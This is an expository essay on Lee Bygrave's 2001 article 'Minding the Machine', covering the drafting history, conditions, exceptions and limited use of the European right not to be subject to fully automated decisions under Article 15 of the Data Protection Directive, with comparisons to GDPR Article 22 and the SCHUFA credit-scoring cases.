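# Lee Bygrave's 2001 article "Minding the Machine" and the European right against fully automated decisions

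## The article, the law it examines and the reasons for that law

*Minding the Machine*, by Lee Bygrave (2001), closely examines Article 15 of the EC Data Protection Directive of 1995 (Directive 95/46/EC), which set rules on how organisations could collect, use and pass on information about people. Article 15 gave every person a qualified right not to be subject to certain decisions made by a computer alone, such as an employer's rejection of a job application purely on the result of a computerised psychological test. The Directive was the EU's general data protection law until the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR contains a successor to the right.

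When he wrote the article, Bygrave was a research fellow at the Norwegian Research Centre for Computers and Law, attached to the University of Oslo's law faculty. He had received his doctorate there in May 2000, and the book based on his thesis, *Data Protection Law* (2002), devotes one of its four parts to profiling. The article first appeared in *Privacy Law and Policy Reporter* in 2000 (volume 7, number 4). *Computer Law and Security Report* reprinted it in 2001 (volume 17, number 1, pages 17–24), and he cites that version in later work. His central question was how far Article 15 could have "a meaningful impact on automated profiling practices". He thought the provision was among the most innovative in the Directive and "one of the most difficult to construe properly".

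### What Article 15 required

An EU directive is a law that requires member states to achieve a result but lets each do so through its own legislation, so a person in France or Ireland relied on the French or Irish statute that implemented the Directive. The European Parliament's *Personal data protection*, a short summary of the Directive, describes the objective as the free movement of data within the Community and a high level of protection for individuals as the means of achieving it. Bygrave attributes the inclusion of Article 15 partly to the aim of providing that high level of protection.

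Article 15(1) required each state to grant every person a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies to a decision that has legal effects for the person or "significantly affects him", if the decision is based solely on automated data processing meant to assess "certain personal aspects" of that person, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. A second paragraph adds exceptions for some contracts and for decisions that a statute authorises.

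The provision is worded as a right, not a ban. Bygrave points out that a state could comply by letting people object, and an organisation could then keep making fully automated decisions about everyone who did not. Norway's legislators took this approach when they applied the Directive from outside the EU. A state could also forbid such decisions, subject to the exceptions, as Belgium's legislators did in 1998. The same provision could therefore require individuals to object in one country and require organisations to avoid such decisions in another, unless an exception applied.

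Article 15(1) gave people a stronger right than Article 14(a), the most similar provision in the Directive. Article 14(a) let people object to the processing of their data in general, but only on "compelling legitimate grounds", and national legislation could override it. People covered by Article 15(1) did not have to give any grounds.

### From a French ban to a European right

The idea of a right against fully automated decisions comes from France. A news report had revealed that the French government planned to link all the data it held on its citizens through a unique identifier, in a database named SAFARI. The scandal led to the data protection act of 6 January 1978. Christian Djeffal's *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (2020) draws the legislators' reasons from the parliamentary report of 1977. They had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United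 States, which Djeffal connects with the much later argument over software that predicts reoffending. The database was already a concern, but they were also imagining a future of automated decisions. They feared that decisions would lose their "humane character" and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all where a computer would have to interpret the law. They also acknowledged that human decisions can be fallible.

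The wording passed through five main versions between the first French bill and the Directive:

| Text | Decisions covered | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| French bill, August 1976 | Court and administrative decisions that appraise human conduct | Automated processing of information, as the sole basis |
| French Act, January 1978 | Court, administrative and private decisions that appraise human conduct | Automated processing that describes the person's profile or personality; for courts as any basis, for the others as the sole basis |
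| Commission proposal, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions that assess the person's conduct | Automatic processing of personal data defining a profile or personality, as the sole basis |
| Amended proposal, October 1992 | Administrative and private decisions that adversely affect the person | Automatic processing defining a personality profile, and nothing else |
| Directive, 1995 | Any decision with legal effects for the person or a significant effect on the person | Automated processing of data meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", and nothing else |

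The French parliament extended the bill's rule to private bodies but limited it to processing that produced a profile or a description of personality. The rule was strictest for courts because the sentence about them omits the word *seul* ("sole"), so a judge appraising someone's conduct could not use such a profile even to support a decision. Section 3 of the Act added a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results.

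Few countries followed. Portugal's law of 1991 and Spain's of 1992 are the only other national precedents that Bygrave lists from before the Directive. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, does not cover the subject.

In 1990 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a rule that took over much of the French wording. The proposal gave a right to the data subject, the person whom the data concern, instead of forbidding a type of decision as the French Act had. It left out the stricter rule for courts and included no exceptions to the right.

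The European Parliament gave its opinion on 11 March 1992, and the Commission's amended proposal followed on 15 October, according to drafting papers collected by CIPIL, the University of Cambridge's centre for intellectual property and information law. Parliament wanted to allow automated assessments that the person had requested or consented to. In exchange, it wanted people to be able to learn and challenge the "information and arguments" behind a result that went against them. The Commission rejected the exception for consent because it thought consent protects nobody when the two sides are as unequal as an employer and a job-seeker. It added its own exceptions, for contracts and statutory authority, and limited the right to adverse decisions.

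The Council, where the member governments sit, adopted the final definition in its common position of 1995. This version dropped the terms "adversely" and "personality profile". According to Djeffal, the governments had disagreed over whether to have such a rule at all, though no published reasoning survives to explain the changes they made. Interpreters rely heavily on the Commission's 1992 commentary, but it explains a draft whose key terms the Directive no longer contains. Bygrave warns his readers of this when he uses the commentary.

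### Making a profile and using one

Bygrave defines profiling as inferring a set of characteristics, usually behavioural, about a person or group, and then treating that person or group, or somebody else, in light of those characteristics. In the first component, *profile generation*, an analyst or software searches personal data for patterns and sequences and uses probabilistic reasoning to derive a set of assumptions. The second, *profile application*, is the use of those assumptions to search for someone or make a decision about them.

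In the generation step, a lender might study the records of past customers and find a combination of traits that tends to go with missed payments. In the application step, the lender's software compares a new applicant with that pattern and turns her down. On its face, Article 15 restricts only the second step, so the applicant may have a complaint under it, but the past customers whose records were used to find the pattern do not.

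The Commission's 1990 proposal for a companion directive on telecommunications privacy would have gone further, forbidding phone companies to use subscriber data "to set up electronic profiles of the subscribers". Later drafts omitted the clause. The official reason was subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should leave to its member states what they can do adequately themselves. No provision of the Data Protection Directive specifically addressed the making of profiles, and Bygrave notes that the same was true of the vast majority of data protection laws. He does expect the Directive to have some indirect effect on the making of profiles, because the two components blur in practice and a rule on one can influence the other. He gives no example, so this is best taken as a reasonable guess.

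Bygrave also finds Article 15 odd for a data protection rule because it governs a type of decision, while most such rules govern what an organisation does with data. This brings it close to administrative law, which governs how public authorities make decisions. He sees no large practical significance in the difference in form, since every decision involves processing data. From the comparison with administrative law, he predicts that in countries where citizens can already appeal widely against government decisions, Article 15 should make more difference to private companies, whose decisions are not open to such appeals.

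### The reasons for the rule

Two of the reasons that Bygrave reconstructs come from the Commission itself. In 1990 it explained that the provision protected a person's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to him. Powerful institutions held extensive profiles of people, and if they decided solely on someone's "data shadow", the picture of him formed by their records, he would lose "the capacity to influence decision-making processes within those institutions". In 1992 it added that the people responsible for deciding might defer to the machine and give up their responsibility, because what it produces with sophisticated software "has an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". This is recognisably the same fear of a flight from responsibility that the French legislators had.

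Bygrave openly infers the third reason from the Commission's remarks. He writes that one can "read into" them a concern that people's data images, although thin and often misleading, will "usurp the constitutive authority of the physical self", so that the file determines who somebody is in place of the living person. From this he derives a threat of alienation and a threat to human dignity. There is no mention of dignity in either of the Commission passages he quotes. He relies on an essay he published with Jens Petter Berg in 1995 and on the statement in the Directive's preamble that data-processing systems "are designed to serve man".

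In 2000 Bygrave's central concern was the shrinking part that people play in decisions about them. In his later paper on the GDPR and its forerunners, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, he puts dignity "in the face of machine determinism" first, although that reason has the weakest support in the drafting papers. He adds machine error and undue discrimination as further anxieties.

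The Commission's second reason does not fit easily with the rule it was meant to justify. It concerns people who are nominally in charge but defer to the computer, whereas Article 15 applies to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The reason supports the rule only if a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps counts as automated. There is some evidence for the concern. Bygrave cites work on what psychologists call automation bias, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, in which people missed events that the computer failed to flag and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other reliable indicators.

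Djeffal observes that the Commission, by writing of a danger that "may become a major problem in future", conceded that it was not yet one. Bygrave agreed in 2000 that fully automated decisions of this kind seemed "far from widespread". But computers already helped to set credit ratings, insurance premiums and welfare entitlements, and Norway's housing aid scheme was largely, though not fully, automated. Bygrave expected the source of the data to change. Until shortly before he wrote, most assessments had used information that the person supplied for the purpose, which is at least a modest form of participation. If organisations drew instead on databases that others had already filled, they could decide without asking the person anything. That prediction gives a concrete mechanism for the Commission's concern about the data shadow, which makes the first reason the best supported of the three.

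### Whether a machine might be fairer

The case for the rule assumes that a human decision is worth having. Kamarinou, Millard and Singh questioned this in *Machine learning with personal data* (2016), arguing that machines may soon overcome certain limitations of human decision-makers and make "demonstrably fair" decisions. They suggested that in some contexts it might already make sense to reverse the usual safeguard and let people appeal to a machine against a human's decision. Celeste and De Gregorio similarly write in *Digital Humanism* that automated systems can in principle be more accurate, faster and fairer than people, which appears to conflict with the approach of EU data protection law.

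Bygrave quotes the 2016 argument and replies that the rule, by then Article 22 of the GDPR, is selective enough. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which call for special scrutiny, so it is not an objection to machine decisions as such. The reply also applies to Article 15, which had a comparable threshold.

The rule leaves trivial decisions alone, which answers the charge that it is too broad but is a weaker answer to the claim about fairness. If software really does judge loan applicants more evenly than bank staff, then loans are exactly where one would want to use it. The original reasons for the rule offer a better defence, because most of them do not depend on machines being worse judges. For example, a person can be denied a say in a decision even when the decision is accurate. The concern that people will defer to machines is easier to challenge,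 because it assumes that the output deserves less trust than it gets. The argument from participation also has a gap, because an official who decides from a paper file without hearing anyone is also judging a data shadow, and Article 15 does not apply to that official.

Where a state granted a right, as Norway did, someone who preferred an automated decision could choose not to use the right. A prohibition like Belgium's removed that choice unless an exception applied, so the argument of Kamarinou, Millard and Singh is strongest against a prohibition.

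## How Bygrave reads the four conditions for the right

Article 15(1) is a single long sentence, which Bygrave breaks into four conditions. All of them must hold before a person has the right:

1. There is a decision about the person.
2. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them significantly.
3. The decision rests solely on automated data processing.
4. The purpose of the processing is to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of the person.

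Bygrave finds the four conditions quite ambiguous and gets little help from the Directive's preamble or drafting papers, so he argues mostly from the purpose of the rule and from everyday examples.

### A decision

Neither the Directive nor its drafting papers explain what counts as a decision. Bygrave takes deciding about a person to ordinarily mean adopting an attitude, opinion or stance towards them. This can take the form of an order or an answer to a request, or it can lead to an attempt to influence the person without their knowledge.

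It is hard to tell a decision from the steps around it, because organisations also produce plans, suggestions and advice, which can prepare the way for a formal decision or make one unnecessary. Bygrave reads "decision" broadly, partly because of the rule's purpose and partly because the other conditions already narrow the rule in detail. A bank therefore does not escape Article 15 by labelling its software's output "advice". But the outcome must bind the decision-maker to some degree, meaning that the decision-maker is likely to act on it. Bygrave derives this requirement from the ordinary idea of a decision and from the second condition, since an outcome that nobody acts on will hardly affect anyone.

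This test assumes that whoever produces the outcome also acts on it. It is harder to apply when a credit agency sells a score to a bank, because the agency produces the score and the bank refuses the loan. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted "decision" broadly under Article 22 of the GDPR, according to the legal publisher Lexxion.

Bygrave's test case is the advertising banner on websites. By 2000, many banners changed their content or format automatically in response to browsing data stored in cookies, small files that a website leaves on a visitor's computer. One could argue that this involves no decision, because the word "decision" normally refers to a mental act and no human considers the visitor before the banner changes.

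Bygrave thinks there is a better case for calling software's output a decision. He argues that the word deserves a broad reading and that software's logical processes are similar enough to those of a human mind to treat the two alike for this purpose. He also argues that there is a human decision-maker, the person responsible for programming the software, even if that person is not directly involved.

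Either argument would be enough on its own. The second is weaker, because Bygrave has said that a decision ordinarily involves a stance, and a programmer who writes one rule for millions of visitors has no stance towards any particular visitor. The company that runs the banner would be a more natural candidate for the decision-maker, since it chose to let the software's output take effect.

In a footnote, Bygrave limits the second argument to the software of his day. He thought that "intelligent agents", programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy and capacity to learn, might one day become so autonomous that it would be hard to link their behaviour to any particular human. Even then, he expected that the law could probably attribute their decisions to some humans, though he did not say how. Greater autonomy does not weaken his first argument, which rests only on a likeness between software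 and minds. In his later paper on machine learning, he still describes machine intelligence as dependent on humans but does not rule out less dependent forms, which might arise if many learning systems were combined in complex networks. He also writes that it remains difficult to tell when a "decision" has occurred, and that machine learning makes the difficulty "particularly acute".

### Legal or significant effects

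A decision has legal effects if it can alter or determine a person's rights or duties, in part or in full. The phrase "significantly affects" is much less clear. Bygrave asks whether the effect must be economic, whether the person's own view of the effect matters, and whether the decision must go against the person's interests.

Bygrave doubts that only economic effects count. One aim stated in the Directive's preamble is a high level of protection, and Article 23, on compensation, probably covers non-material loss as well. The text of Article 23 does not settle this, so he relies on a 1990 remark by the Commission that damage "covers both physical and non-physical damage". The English preamble also mentions compensation for "any damage", but he gives the word "any" little weight because it is missing from the French, German, Danish and Swedish versions.

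If non-material effects count, being judged by a machine might itself be one. Bygrave suggests that the insult to a person's integrity and dignity could be significant in some circumstances, such as when the person had no reason to expect a fully automated decision or there was no good justification for it. He needs this restriction because the second condition would otherwise exclude no fully automated judgement of a person. His suggestion also depends on dignity, which is the least well documented of the reasons for the rule.

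The concern for dignity leads Bygrave to give some weight to how the person perceives the decision, but the legal weight of that perception depends on how far a considerable number of other people would regard it as reasonable. A decision can also harm someone who is content with it. For example, a loan customer may be happy with an offer that is worse than the one she qualified for.

On the third question, Bygrave concludes that the decision must be "significantly adverse in its consequences". He accepts that the removal of "adversely" from the final text might show an intention to widen the right, but he still finds it "extremely doubtful" that the right covers a decision with purely beneficial effects. He also notes that some adverse effects are too trivial to be significant.

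Bygrave's reading restores most of what the legislators had removed. He bases it partly on Article 15(2), which allows an automated decision when the organisation grants the person's request for a contract. However, that exception can also support the opposite conclusion, since it would be unnecessary if the right never covered favourable decisions. His reading is easier to defend on practical grounds, because few people will object to a decision that only benefits them.

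Advertising shows where the threshold might lie. In its 1992 commentary, the Commission wrote that sending a brochure to people selected by computer does not adversely affect them. The German commentators Dammann and Simitis likewise thought in 1997 that direct advertising was too trivial to matter. Bygrave again urges caution about relying on the Commission's commentary, but this makes little difference here because he also requires an adverse effect.

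His own exception is "weblining". *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017) defines this as a website using data about a visitor's online activities to charge her more than other customers, or to refuse her something that others can buy. Bygrave argues that weblining could affect her significantly if it involves unfair discrimination. A banner that shows some visitors a higher price might meet the condition, but one that only changes which shoe it advertises probably would not. He does not say how large the price difference must be.

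A decision can also be significant when it leaves a person's position unchanged. Bygrave has little doubt that the right may apply when an employer gives job applicants a psychometric test and then hires none of them, even though they are in the same position as before.

### Solely automated processing

One could argue that no decision is based "solely" on automated processing, because people write the programs. Douwe Korff raised this point in 1992. Bygrave rejects such a strict reading because it would deprive Article 15(1) of any practical effect.

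In the 2000 printing he proposes instead that a decision is solely automated when a person "fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome". A decision formally attributed to a member of staff is still solely automated if it originates in a computer's output and nobody actively assesses that output before it becomes the decision. For example, a manager who signs computer-generated rejections without reading them does not take those decisions out of Article 15.

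This test addresses the difficulty with the Commission's second reason for the rule, the fear that officials would defer to the computer, because it brings at least the clearest cases of deference within the right. The 1992 commentary also supports the test. There the Commission objected to "the strict application by the user" of a system's results and insisted that "human judgement must have its place". Its first example was a job-seeker rejected solely on a computerised psychological test, and its second was an employer using such software to rank applicants solely by a personality test.

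The second example goes further than the first, because a ranking is not yet a rejection. If producing the list already violates the principle, a human choice at the end may not make the process acceptable. Bygrave quotes the example but does not discuss this implication. According to Mendoza and Bygrave, the German Federal Court of Justice looked instead at the final step in a 2014 credit-scoring case, and found no solely automated decision because a person had made the actual decision about credit.

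The test for "solely" must be consistent with the argument about the banner, in which the programmer counted as a human decision-maker. If programming also counted as human influence under this test, no decision would be solely automated. The two positions are compatible if a programmer can be responsible for a decision without influencing the particular case. Bygrave does not draw this distinction, but his test concerns the outcome of "a particular decision-making process", which allows for it.

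He also leaves open how much a person must do. Real influence and active assessment usually go together, but one can occur without the other. Suppose a loan officer studies every file carefully and agrees with the computer each time. She has assessed the results, so the decisions are presumably not solely automated, yet every applicant gets the answer the software would have given alone. Now suppose she spends ten seconds on each file and overrules the computer once a year. She clearly influenced that one outcome, but it is much harder to say whether she influenced the others.

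Bygrave later made the requirement somewhat firmer, writing in his paper on machine learning that the human involved cannot "slavishly comply" with an algorithm's recommendation and must actively consider its merits before deciding. This rules out rubber-stamping more clearly, but it still sets no minimum for that person's time, information or authority. The test also depends on what happened inside the organisation, which the person affected can rarely observe.

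### Certain personal aspects

The fourth condition limits the kind of assessment the computer makes. Since the final text no longer mentions a "personality profile", Bygrave concludes that the organisation need not draw up a formal one. But in practice it will have to use some profiling technique and create some sort of profile of the person. The profile need not be unfavourable.

Bygrave notes that the provision refers to "data", not "personal data". This matters for clickstream data, such as the websites someone visits or the keywords they type into a search engine, which may be linked to a computer's internet address and not directly to a named person. It also means Article 15(1) indirectly covers some uses of what he calls abstract profiles, which describe a category of people, such as female university students. But the decision must ultimately rest on a profile of the individual who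 objects to it. The research network FIDIS likewise read Article 15 as applying even when using a profile does not involve collecting data about an identifiable individual.

The word "certain" implies that some personal aspects do not count. Bygrave infers from the examples in the text, such as creditworthiness and conduct, that the data must serve to evaluate a person's character (their abilities, behaviour, preferences or needs) and that the aspect must have some complexity. Blood type or reaction speed alone would probably not qualify, but reaction speed might if an organisation combined it with other data to judge whether someone had been diligent or negligent. The aspects may concern a person's working or private life, and they need not be unique to that person.

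Bygrave compares two refusals by a bank. In the first, a cash machine refuses a withdrawal because the customer's account has too little credit. The decision is automatic and may be very inconvenient, but the machine has only compared a sum with a limit, so Article 15(1) does not apply. The Commission had used the same example in 1992. In the second refusal, the bank's software analyses the customer's payment history and refuses on that basis. The bank is evaluating creditworthiness in the personal sense that the provision covers, so this decision meets the fourth condition.

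The case is harder when a computer decides whether someone is eligible for a retirement pension based only on their income and financial assets. A 1997 Norwegian government report concluded that such a decision fell outside the rule, but conceded that the boundary was relatively unclear. Bygrave sees no obvious answer but finds "solid grounds" for including the decision. Income and assets look neutral, but together they form a rudimentary personality profile, and it may be possible to infer hidden aspects of character from them. They also give a reasonable indication of creditworthiness, which the provision names.

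The argument about creditworthiness is not convincing. Under Article 15(1) the processing must be *intended* to evaluate a personal aspect, and a pension office that checks income against a threshold does not intend to find out whether the applicant repays debts. Bygrave also leaves cash machines outside the rule, although a bank balance gives some indication of creditworthiness. His remaining point is about combining data, but it is unclear why two financial figures should reveal character when one does not. The Norwegian report is more convincing on this case, at least if the office uses the figures for nothing else.

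The condition about personal aspects no longer appears in this form in Article 22 of the GDPR. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) also lists four conditions for that article, but it leaves out personal aspects and counts "solely" and "automated data processing" separately.

### One applicant and the house of cards

Suppose a job applicant takes an online personality test. Software scores her answers for reliability and, because her score is below the cut-off, sends her a rejection without anyone at the company looking at the result.

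The company has refused her request for a job and acts on the refusal, so there is a decision. She probably had no legal right to the job, so her case depends on whether the refusal affects her significantly. It does, because she loses the chance of employment, even though her situation is the same as before she applied. No human assessed the score, so the processing was solely automated. The score rates her reliability, which is one of the personal aspects that Article 15(1) names. All four conditions hold, so she has the right unless an exception applies.

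A change to any one of these facts can remove it. Bygrave does not take the example through such variations, but they follow from his reading:

| What changes | Condition that fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The software records her score, but the company is only trying out the test and will not act on it | A decision | The result does not bind the company |
| The score determines only whether she receives a brochure about future vacancies | Legal or significant effects | The effect is too trivial |
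| A recruiter reads her answers, considers the score and then rejects her | Solely automated processing | A person has actively assessed the result |
| The software rejects her because her application arrived after the deadline | Certain personal aspects | The company has not evaluated her character |

Bygrave compares the right to "a house of cards" because if one condition fails, the right does not apply, however clearly the case meets the others. He thought the data processing practices common in 2000 made this house "quite easy to topple".

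Making the conditions cumulative is reasonable in itself, since it stops the rule from applying to cash machines and brochures. The problem is combining cumulative conditions with so much ambiguity. If an applicant had a 70 per cent chance of persuading a court on each of the four points, and the points were independent, her chance of succeeding on all four would be only about 24 per cent.

The third condition is also the easiest for an organisation to avoid. An employer can add a recruiter to review the scores, and the same people may still be rejected. It could not make a rejection trivial, or replace a personality test with a check of dates, without changing how it treats applicants. A token review would not be enough under Bygrave's test, but the applicant would have to find out that the review was token. Bygrave expected the right to become harder to defeat as automated profiling spread.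 More profiling would produce more decisions that meet the other three conditions, but it would not stop employers from adding a recruiter.

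## The exceptions, the remedy and why the right was little used

A person whose case met all four conditions could still lose the right, because Article 15(2) required every member state to make two exceptions. One covered fully automated decisions that an organisation made while entering into or carrying out a contract. The other covered those authorised by a statute that also protected the person's legitimate interests.

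### The two exceptions

Under the Directive's contract exception, an organisation that grants a person's request may decide by computer alone and owes her nothing further. If it refuses, it must have "suitable measures" in place to safeguard her interests, such as arrangements that allow her to put her point of view.

Bygrave reads two requirements into that example that are not in the text. He presumes that the people formally responsible for the decision must receive the affected person's view and take it into account, and that she must be able to give it before they make a final decision. A complaints form enclosed with the rejection letter would come too late. He infers the first requirement from the purpose of the rule and cites German commentators for both. The Commission's 1992 commentary supports him. It accepted that a lender could approve loans on a score alone, but where the score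 was negative it suggested delaying the answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Bygrave thinks a chance to be heard is also relevant to decisions authorised by statute, and that other measures may be suitable too.

On this reading, the exception largely stops applying to anyone who uses the safeguard. Once a loan officer has listened to an applicant and weighed what she said, the decision is no longer solely automated by Bygrave's test, so a refusal comes from the computer alone only if the applicant does not give her views.

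Bygrave's main criticism is that the exception for requests the organisation grants seems to assume, wrongly in his view, that getting what one asked for is never a problem. In his first example, a customer considering a loan uses a bank's automated assessment and is content with the offer, but the software has ignored details of her situation that would have brought her a larger loan on better repayment terms. In his second, an employer hires an applicant solely on the result of a psychometric test. She may find the test demeaning, or it may have failed to reveal that she was qualified for a better position.

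These examples expose a flaw in the exception for granted requests. Bygrave already holds that a purely beneficial decision does not trigger the right, so the exception matters only when a decision looks favourable but also does harm, which is when the person most needs someone to check the result. The loan example is the less certain of the two, because the customer has not yet applied for anything. If she later asked for a specific sum and the bank offered less, she could argue that it had not granted her request.

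Belgium's legislators avoided the flaw by not exempting granted requests. Their statute, as FIDIS translates it, requires appropriate safeguards in any agreement that relies on the exception, including at least a chance for the person to put his case "in a useful way".

Article 9 adds an exception for journalism, art and literature where this is necessary to reconcile privacy with freedom of expression. Bygrave struggles to find a use for it. He suggests a future "automated journalism" that portrays people's characters by combining data from the internet, but is unsure that this would involve a decision at all. The long list of general exceptions in Article 13(1), however, does not apply to Article 15.

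### What an objection achieves

Suppose the job applicant successfully objects to the software's rejection. According to Bygrave, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, here the employer) must then critically review the criteria behind the decision. It does not have to change or add to them, although he thinks a review might well lead to changes. The employer could re-examine its cut-off score, conclude that it was sensible and let the rejection stand.

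This is a weak remedy for a right "not to be subject to" a decision. The same words could support a stronger one, in which the rejection no longer stands and a person reconsiders the application. Bygrave does not explain why he prefers the weaker version. FIDIS found it unclear whether someone could have an automated decision annulled after it was made. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, say that some member states give citizens a right to challenge the decision and ask for a "human in the loop". That could help the applicant more than a review of the criteria, since a recruiter who reads her file might hire her without changing the cut-off.

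To challenge a decision, a person would first need to know how the software reached it. Article 12(a) of the Directive gave people a right to know the "logic involved" in automated processing of their data, at least for decisions that Article 15(1) covers. Bygrave infers from this right that an organisation, such as an employer, must understand the automated steps well enough to explain them on request. It must also document them and keep the documentation available to people inside and outside the organisation. The documentation must at least list the categories of data that the software uses and describe each category's role in the decision.

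This derivation is persuasive. On Bygrave's reading, an employer that bought its test software from a supplier could not simply reply that only the supplier knows how the test works.

Recital 41, part of the Directive's preamble, limits what the organisation must tell the person. Her right to know the logic "must not adversely affect trade secrets or intellectual property", including the copyright in the software, but the organisation must not refuse her all information on these grounds. Bygrave left open how hard it would be to balance the two. Much depends on what it means to describe the "role" of a category. An employer could say that the test measures reliability without saying that reliability accounts for most of the score. French and British law both let organisations withhold the exact weights.

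### Rights, bans and a mixture

Italy combined Norway's right to object with Belgium's prohibition. According to *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, Italy's 2003 data protection code prohibited courts and public authorities from assessing a person's conduct solely by automated profiling. The code gave people only a qualified right to object against private companies, where Bygrave had expected the rule to matter most.

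The choice between a right to object and a ban also mattered for enforcement. A right to object helps only people who know there is something to object to, whereas a regulator could in principle enforce a ban without waiting for a complaint.

### A weak provision and a core principle

Bygrave's article ends by asking whether Article 15 is "all dressed up but nowhere to go". He faults the provision for being as fragile as a house of cards, for its complexity and for the lack of authoritative guidance on it. He thinks much better of the principle behind it, which he formulates as a rule that a fully automated assessment of someone's character should not be the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects their interests. In his view, organisations could learn from this principle roughly where the limits of profiling lay.

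He also saw others beginning to apply the principle. The International Labour Office's code of practice on workers' data says that employers should not base decisions about a worker solely on automated processing of that worker's data. It adds that data from electronic monitoring should not be the only factor in evaluating performance.

Bygrave wanted most, if not all, future data protection laws to include the principle. He regarded it as one of the core principles of data protection and a significant, though imperfect, counterweight to profiling. The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities, ranked it lower. When it set out in 1998 what a country outside the EU needed in order to receive European data, it treated the principle as an "additional" one for particular types of processing.

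The Working Party nevertheless wanted the principle in the safe harbor agreement, which set the conditions for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, but the version the Commission approved on 26 July 2000 omitted it. Bygrave regretted this mainly because of the precedent. If the EU did not insist on the principle with the United States, it would probably not insist on it with anyone else, and other governments had shown little interest in adopting it voluntarily. Canada's new privacy statute for the private sector and the bill then before the Australian parliament both left it out.

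His forecast was largely right. Mendoza and Bygrave list only five jurisdictions outside Europe that had copied the rule by 2017: Macau in 2005, Senegal in 2008, Angola in 2011, Lesotho in 2012 and South Africa in 2013. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the safe harbor decision in 2015, but by then the agreement had governed transfers to the United States for fifteen years.

### The SCHUFA judgment of 2014

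The best-known court case on the rule arose after a German woman was at first refused car finance because SCHUFA, a credit agency, had supplied incorrect information about her. According to the background note to *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), a press release from Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, SCHUFA then sent her a credit report and an overview of the data behind her score. The score estimates how likely people like her are to meet their financial obligations. She wanted to know more, and the law firm Hunton writes that the court had to decide whether SCHUFA must also disclose how its algorithm weighed the various factors and how it composed the reference groups.

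On 28 January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice ruled against her. A credit agency had to disclose which personal data it stored and which of those data it had used to calculate the score. It did not have to disclose the weights or the comparison groups, because the German legislature had wanted to protect agencies' trade secrets, in particular the scoring formula.

The judgment dealt only briefly with the German version of Article 15. Mendoza and Bygrave quote the central passage, where the court says that scoring amounts to an automated decision only if the responsible body decides solely on the score, "ohne weitere inhaltliche Prüfung" (without any further examination of the substance). The rule does not apply if the score only informs a decision that a human has yet to make. In the court's view, SCHUFA's software had only prepared the evidence.

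This test is close to Bygrave's, since both depend on whether anyone examined the computer's result before acting on it. It is difficult to apply here, as with any score that an agency sells to a lender, because two companies are involved. A claimant who sues the agency cannot easily show how carefully the lender's staff examined her case. If she sues the lender instead, she may learn only that her score was low.

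CIPL (2024), a think tank on data policy, says the 2014 judgment placed credit scoring outside the right of access in Article 12(a). That overstates the ruling, because the agency still had to disclose the data. CIPL also notes that the EU's Court of Justice later reached a different conclusion in another SCHUFA case. Even so, the 2014 judgment remained influential on trade secrets. In a 2025 ruling reproduced in Bavaria's legal database, a regional court still cited it as the authority for treating SCHUFA's algorithms and weights as secret (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The court also described calculating the score as a mass procedure "without human intervention".

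### How little people used the right

Bygrave predicted that the right would be weak, but he could not measure how often people used it. Most member states notified the Commission of their implementing laws only in 2000 and 2001, so there was hardly any practice to study.

Later accounts agree that the right was little used. FIDIS looked at the provision in its work on profiling and "did not find case law regarding this article". According to Edwards and Veale, lawyers hardly noticed Article 15 or the right to know the logic, and people "scarcely ever litigated" either. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, writes that the predecessor of Article 22 "has hardly been applied in practice". None of these experts' remarks rests on a count of cases across the member states.

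A search for court judgments can also miss the work of regulators. Austria's data protection commission issued several decisions between 2007 and 2013 on people's right to learn about automated decisions. In 2016 the Austrian authority rejected a complaint about marketing because the company had relied on data about a peer group and the effects were too slight. So people did sometimes try to use the right, and at least some of them failed to meet the conditions that Bygrave had found restrictive.

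Narrow drafting is the obvious reason the right was little used, and the SCHUFA and Austrian cases both support it. Edwards and Veale add that very few systems decide without any human involvement, even if that involvement is often nominal. But drafting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because many people would then have invoked the right and lost, and there are almost no court cases. Some cases may be missing because lawyers advised clients against hopeless claims, but most people probably never consulted a lawyer.

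Bygrave thought fully automated decisions were rare in 2000, so people may have had little to complain about in the early years. This explanation is weaker for later years. By 2014, according to Baden-Württemberg's consumer minister, Alexander Bonde, scoring was standard in online shopping and often determined whether a shop would send goods on invoice or demand payment first. An employee is unlikely to have considered each of those orders.

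Enforcement was poor throughout data protection law. *EC data protection Directive survives first official review* (Bygrave, 2003) summarises the Commission's first assessment of the Directive, which found that national authorities lacked resources, organisations' compliance was "very patchy" and people had little awareness of their rights. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that many authorities could not impose serious sanctions. These problems affected every right in the Directive, so they do not explain why this one attracted so little attention. The Commission's report listed at least nine articles that governments and businesses found hard to interpret or apply. Although Article 15 is difficult, it does not appear in Bygrave's summary of that list, most likely because few organisations had ever had to apply it.

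Another possible reason is that people did not know about the right or about the decisions themselves. The European Commission's *First report on the implementation of the Data Protection Directive (95/46/EC)* (2003) gives the results of two online questionnaires. Of the 9,156 individuals who replied, 81 per cent rated public awareness of data protection as insufficient, bad or very bad. Most of the 982 organisations that replied either had no figures on requests for access to personal data or had received fewer than ten in 2001. The Commission warned that the respondents were not a representative sample. People who answer a questionnaire about data protection are presumably more interested in the subject than most, so actual awareness may have been even lower.

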